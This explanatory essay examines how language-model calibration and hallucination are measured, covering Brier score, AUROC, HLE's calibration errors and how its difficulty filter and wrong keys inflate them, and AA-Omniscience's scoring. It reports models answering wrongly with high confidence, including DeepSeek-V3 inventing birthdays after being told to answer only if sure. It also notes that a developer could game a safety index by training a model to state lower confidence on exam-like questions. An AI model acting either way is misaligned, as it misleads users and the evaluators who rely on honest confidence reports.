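The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result of each answer, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score for that answer is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expression on the right is smallest when q equals p, so a model does best when its confidence equals the true chance of being right. Averaged over the bins, the first part is the square of the calibration error. The second part, which *AugMix* calls "refinement", is small when the model's confidence separates answers that are nearly always right from those that are nearly always wrong.

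In the worked example, the first model's Brier score is 0.459 + 0.123, or 0.58. The model that always gives 15% confidence scores 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.13. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better, even though its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A more informative model would score better still. Suppose a third model gives 55% confidence on 200 answers and 5% on the other 800, and is right at exactly those rates. It also gets 150 answers right and has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.09.

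To measure only how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

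| Model, right on 15% of questions | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly says 90% or 70% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always says 15% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Says 55% or 5%, correctly | 0% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The first model's 0.37 means that its most confident answers are the least likely to be right, so its confidence misleads users about which answers to trust. The calibration error alone does not show this, because a model with the same 68% error could still rank its answers well, for instance by giving 99% confidence when it is probably right and 80% when it is almost certainly wrong.

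*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that the probabilities language models assign to the words of their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86, even for a model with only a billion parameters. The paper does not use HLE's questions, and the confidence that a model writes down may be less informative than these probabilities.

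HLE's organisers don't publish a Brier score or an AUROC, but anyone with the individual answers and confidence scores could calculate both in a few minutes.

### HLE's calibration results

At HLE's launch, calibration errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek R1 to 89% for GPT-4o. Phan and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that models give wrong answers confidently instead of recognising when they can't answer a question.

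In April 2025, Han and colleagues looked into why o3's error was so much lower. They compared each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, keeping the answers the same:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (high), text questions | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
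| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The confidence scores from o3 did about as well as random numbers, and those from the other three models did much worse. The o3 scores were spread almost evenly from low to high, and answers with high scores were not clearly more accurate than those with low scores. So o3 had the lowest error mainly because its average confidence was lower. On GSM8k, where it got 96.7% right, its tendency to give lower scores made it underconfident.

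The reported errors seem to be slightly too low. By the formula, the error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which for o1 is 85 points, yet the reported figure is 83%. Random confidence should also give an error of

√(1/3 − a + a²)

for a model with accuracy a. That is 51% for o1 and 41% for o3, against the reported 45% and 36%. The code may be leaving out the bin with the highest confidence, which usually contributes the most to the error. If so, the effect is only a few points, and it is much too small to explain the huge errors at launch.

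The newest figures are on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard at Scale Labs, which has an update from September 2026. The most accurate model, at 54.80%, has a calibration error of 39%. The next two have almost identical accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The 20% error is by far the lowest on the list.

Calibration error has fallen since launch partly because accuracy has risen. If a model reports 95% confidence on every question, its calibration error falls from 90% to 40% as its accuracy rises from 5% to 55%, even though it has become no better at judging its answers. The leading model's results are about what a model would get by reporting 94% every time. The second model's calibration error of 20% means that its average confidence was at most about 67%, so it can't have reported such high confidence on every question. The leaderboard doesn't show whether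 it was more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones.

### How the difficulty filter exaggerates overconfidence

HLE's filter kept questions that the models of 2024 got wrong, which makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right. If the organisers remove the 900 questions it got right and the model answers the remaining 100 as before, with the same confidence, all 100 answers will be wrong and its calibration error will rise from zero to 90%.

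The four launch models that were also in the filter come closest to this case, although their answers varied from run to run. The effect is weaker for newer models but doesn't disappear. Suppose that a new model also gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. The filter removes the questions that the old models solve, which are 800 of those 900 and 20 of the 100 that the new model gets wrong. The new model gets 100 of the remaining 180 questions right, so its accuracy on them is 56% while its confidence is 90%, a gap of 34 points. A model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still have a calibration error in the thirties on HLE.

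Calibration errors are much lower on easier questions. On GSM8k, o4-mini had an average confidence of 99%, an accuracy of 96.9% and a calibration error of 3%, compared with an error of 57% on HLE. But GSM8k is so easy that a model can appear well calibrated by always claiming to be certain. Both o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer and had calibration errors of 4%. Han and colleagues suggest testing calibration on reasoning problems between the two benchmarks in difficulty, which would be much more informative.

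The filter only partly explains the models' overconfidence. Questions about category theory or Tiberian Hebrew look hard, so a well-calibrated model would be less confident on them. Every model that Han and colleagues tested on both sets was less confident on HLE, but most did not lower their confidence nearly enough. People also ask these models hard questions, where a confidently wrong answer is hardest to spot.

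The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of dangerous behaviour, one of which is miscalibration on HLE. Overconfidence is reasonable to include, but a developer could easily improve this score without making the model safer, by training it to state lower confidence on questions that look like exam questions. Adding the AUROC would make this tactic less effective.

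### How wrong keys raise the error

Wrong keys also create apparent overconfidence. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, but 15% of the answer keys are wrong and it never matches a wrong key. Its measured accuracy is then

0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%

which makes the model look overconfident by 13.5 points. For answers at 50% confidence, the gap is only 7.5 points. Wrong keys therefore distort the results most for models that are often right and know it. They mattered little for HLE's launch models, the best of which scored 13.4%, but they matter for today's leading models.

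Zhai and colleagues calculated the calibration error before and after their corrections for HLE-Verified, so the effect can be estimated. A question counts as changed if it has a new problem statement or answer.

| Model | Error on all text questions | Error on changed questions | Fall on changed questions | Rise in accuracy on changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% → 49% | 74% → 45% | 29 | 30 |
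| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% → 32% | 59% → 27% | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% → 36% | 63% → 28% | 35 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% → 46% | 70% → 39% | 31 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 66% → 57% | 79% → 44% | 35 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% → 46% | 70% → 28% | 42 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73% → 63% | 83% → 47% | 36 | 35 |

The last two columns, in percentage points, are nearly the same for every model. The simplest explanation is that the models' confidence hardly changed, while many of their confident answers counted as wrong under the old answer key and right under the new one. Zhai and colleagues' figures support this, since average confidence on the full set barely changed.

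These drops in calibration error are probably upper estimates, like the gains in accuracy, because any repair that wrongly changed an answer key to match the models' confident answers also lowered the error.

Even after the corrections, GPT-5.2 has an error of 36% on the full set. The difficulty filter and the remaining doubtful questions must account for some of that, but the error is so large that some of the overconfidence is probably real.

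### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Collecting confidence scores does little to discourage guessing if the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, as HLE's does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a school exam where a blank answer earns nothing, so a student who is unsure should always guess. The paper describes two imaginary models that know the same things, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses will score higher on most current benchmarks, even though the other is better to rely on.

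Models can still guess when the question discourages it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Facts like this are hard for any model because they follow no pattern. The researchers predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

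They argue for changing how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests of hallucination. A question could come with a confidence threshold t, such as 75%. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

t ÷ (1 − t)

points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

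The third model in the earlier example has 55% confidence in 200 answers and 5% in the other 800. Under ordinary grading, it scores 150 points if it answers everything and only 110 if it abstains on the 800. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer loses a point, so it scores 150 − 850 = −700 if it answers everything and 110 − 90 = 20 if it abstains on the 800.

A single penalty for wrong answers rewards only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about training, where developers can reward abstention in the same way. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, which may suit a quiz but not a question about a drug dose. One earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty, while the paper trains one model to follow the confidence target in its instructions. Benchmark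 developers could likewise ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and report a score for each.

High penalties would be a bad idea on HLE in its present state, because they magnify the effect of wrong keys. Suppose again that 15% of the keys are wrong. A model that solves every question correctly, and so matches none of the wrong keys, would earn these scores per question:

| Threshold | Penalty | Score of a perfect solver that answers everything |
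|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.50 |

At the 90% threshold, the perfect solver would score higher by leaving the whole exam blank. A benchmark that uses such a penalty needs an error rate well below 10%, preferably 1–2%.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) around a penalty for wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Unlike HLE's questions, these came from an AI agent, which drew facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions with short answers, and filtered these for difficulty and ambiguity, with some human review and validation. Artificial Analysis also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

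The agent revises questions in ways similar to human authors. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a case that the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, decided in 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price. This method is inexpensive and makes it easy to add new topics. However, a question drawn from a published source tests recall more than reasoning, and any error in the source carries over into the answer key. Jackson and colleagues do not report auditing the answer keys.

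Models answer without tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

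If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses, the two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts one point, the penalty Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a 50% threshold. But the instructions say "confident" without mentioning 50%, so a model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident will abstain on many questions where an answer would have raised its score.

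The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, and it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. If A is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, it answers H × (1 − A) of all questions incorrectly, and its index is

100 × [A − H × (1 − A)]

The last two columns of this table of launch results are calculated with that formula, except for Claude Opus 4.1's index, which Jackson and colleagues report. Opus 4.1's hallucination rate is calculated from that reported index.

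| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Opus 4.1 had the highest index of the 36 models tested, and only three models scored above zero. A program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a limitation but consider it unimportant in practice, because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

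By late 2026, hallucination rates had come to differ widely between companies. Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm has revised the benchmark since its launch, so small differences from the 2025 figures mean little, but a fall to 4% is far too large for the revision to explain.

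A rate of 59% matters less to a user when the model is more accurate. At that rate, a model that gets 40% of questions right would answer 35% of all questions wrong, while one that gets 90% right would answer only 6% wrong. At a rate of 4%, wrong answers are rare at any accuracy, and the index nearly equals accuracy.

### Why a hallucination rate does not measure calibration

The hallucination rate does not take confidence scores into account. It depends on how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and on how high its confidence must be before it answers. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless describe models with low hallucination rates as better calibrated.

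Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated. It is 90% sure of its answers to 400 questions and 45% sure of its answers to another 600, and is right exactly that often. Two policies give very different results:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 630 | 370 | 0 | 100% | 26 |
| Answer only when at least 50% sure | 360 | 40 | 600 | 6% | 32 |

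The model's knowledge and its ability to assess its own answers are the same in both rows, but its hallucination rate is 100% in one and 6% in the other. The index changes much less because the row with more wrong answers also has more right ones.

A badly calibrated model can have a low hallucination rate. If a model abstains on 900 of 1,000 questions, gives 99% confidence for each of its other 100 answers and gets 50 of them wrong, its hallucination rate is only 5%. Yet its accuracy on the questions it answered is 50%, far below its stated confidence.

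*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that real models have a threshold of this kind. The researchers first measured how confident Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was in its answers to 1,000 questions, then gave it the option to abstain. Gemma's confidence predicted when it would abstain. With no instruction about how sure it should be, it generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, an answer with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, so Gemma would lose points by answering too readily even if its confidence were perfectly accurate.

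The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could therefore come from better self-knowledge, a more cautious policy or both. To find out, testers could ask each model for a best answer and a confidence score on every question, including those on which it would otherwise abstain, and calculate the Brier score and AUROC.
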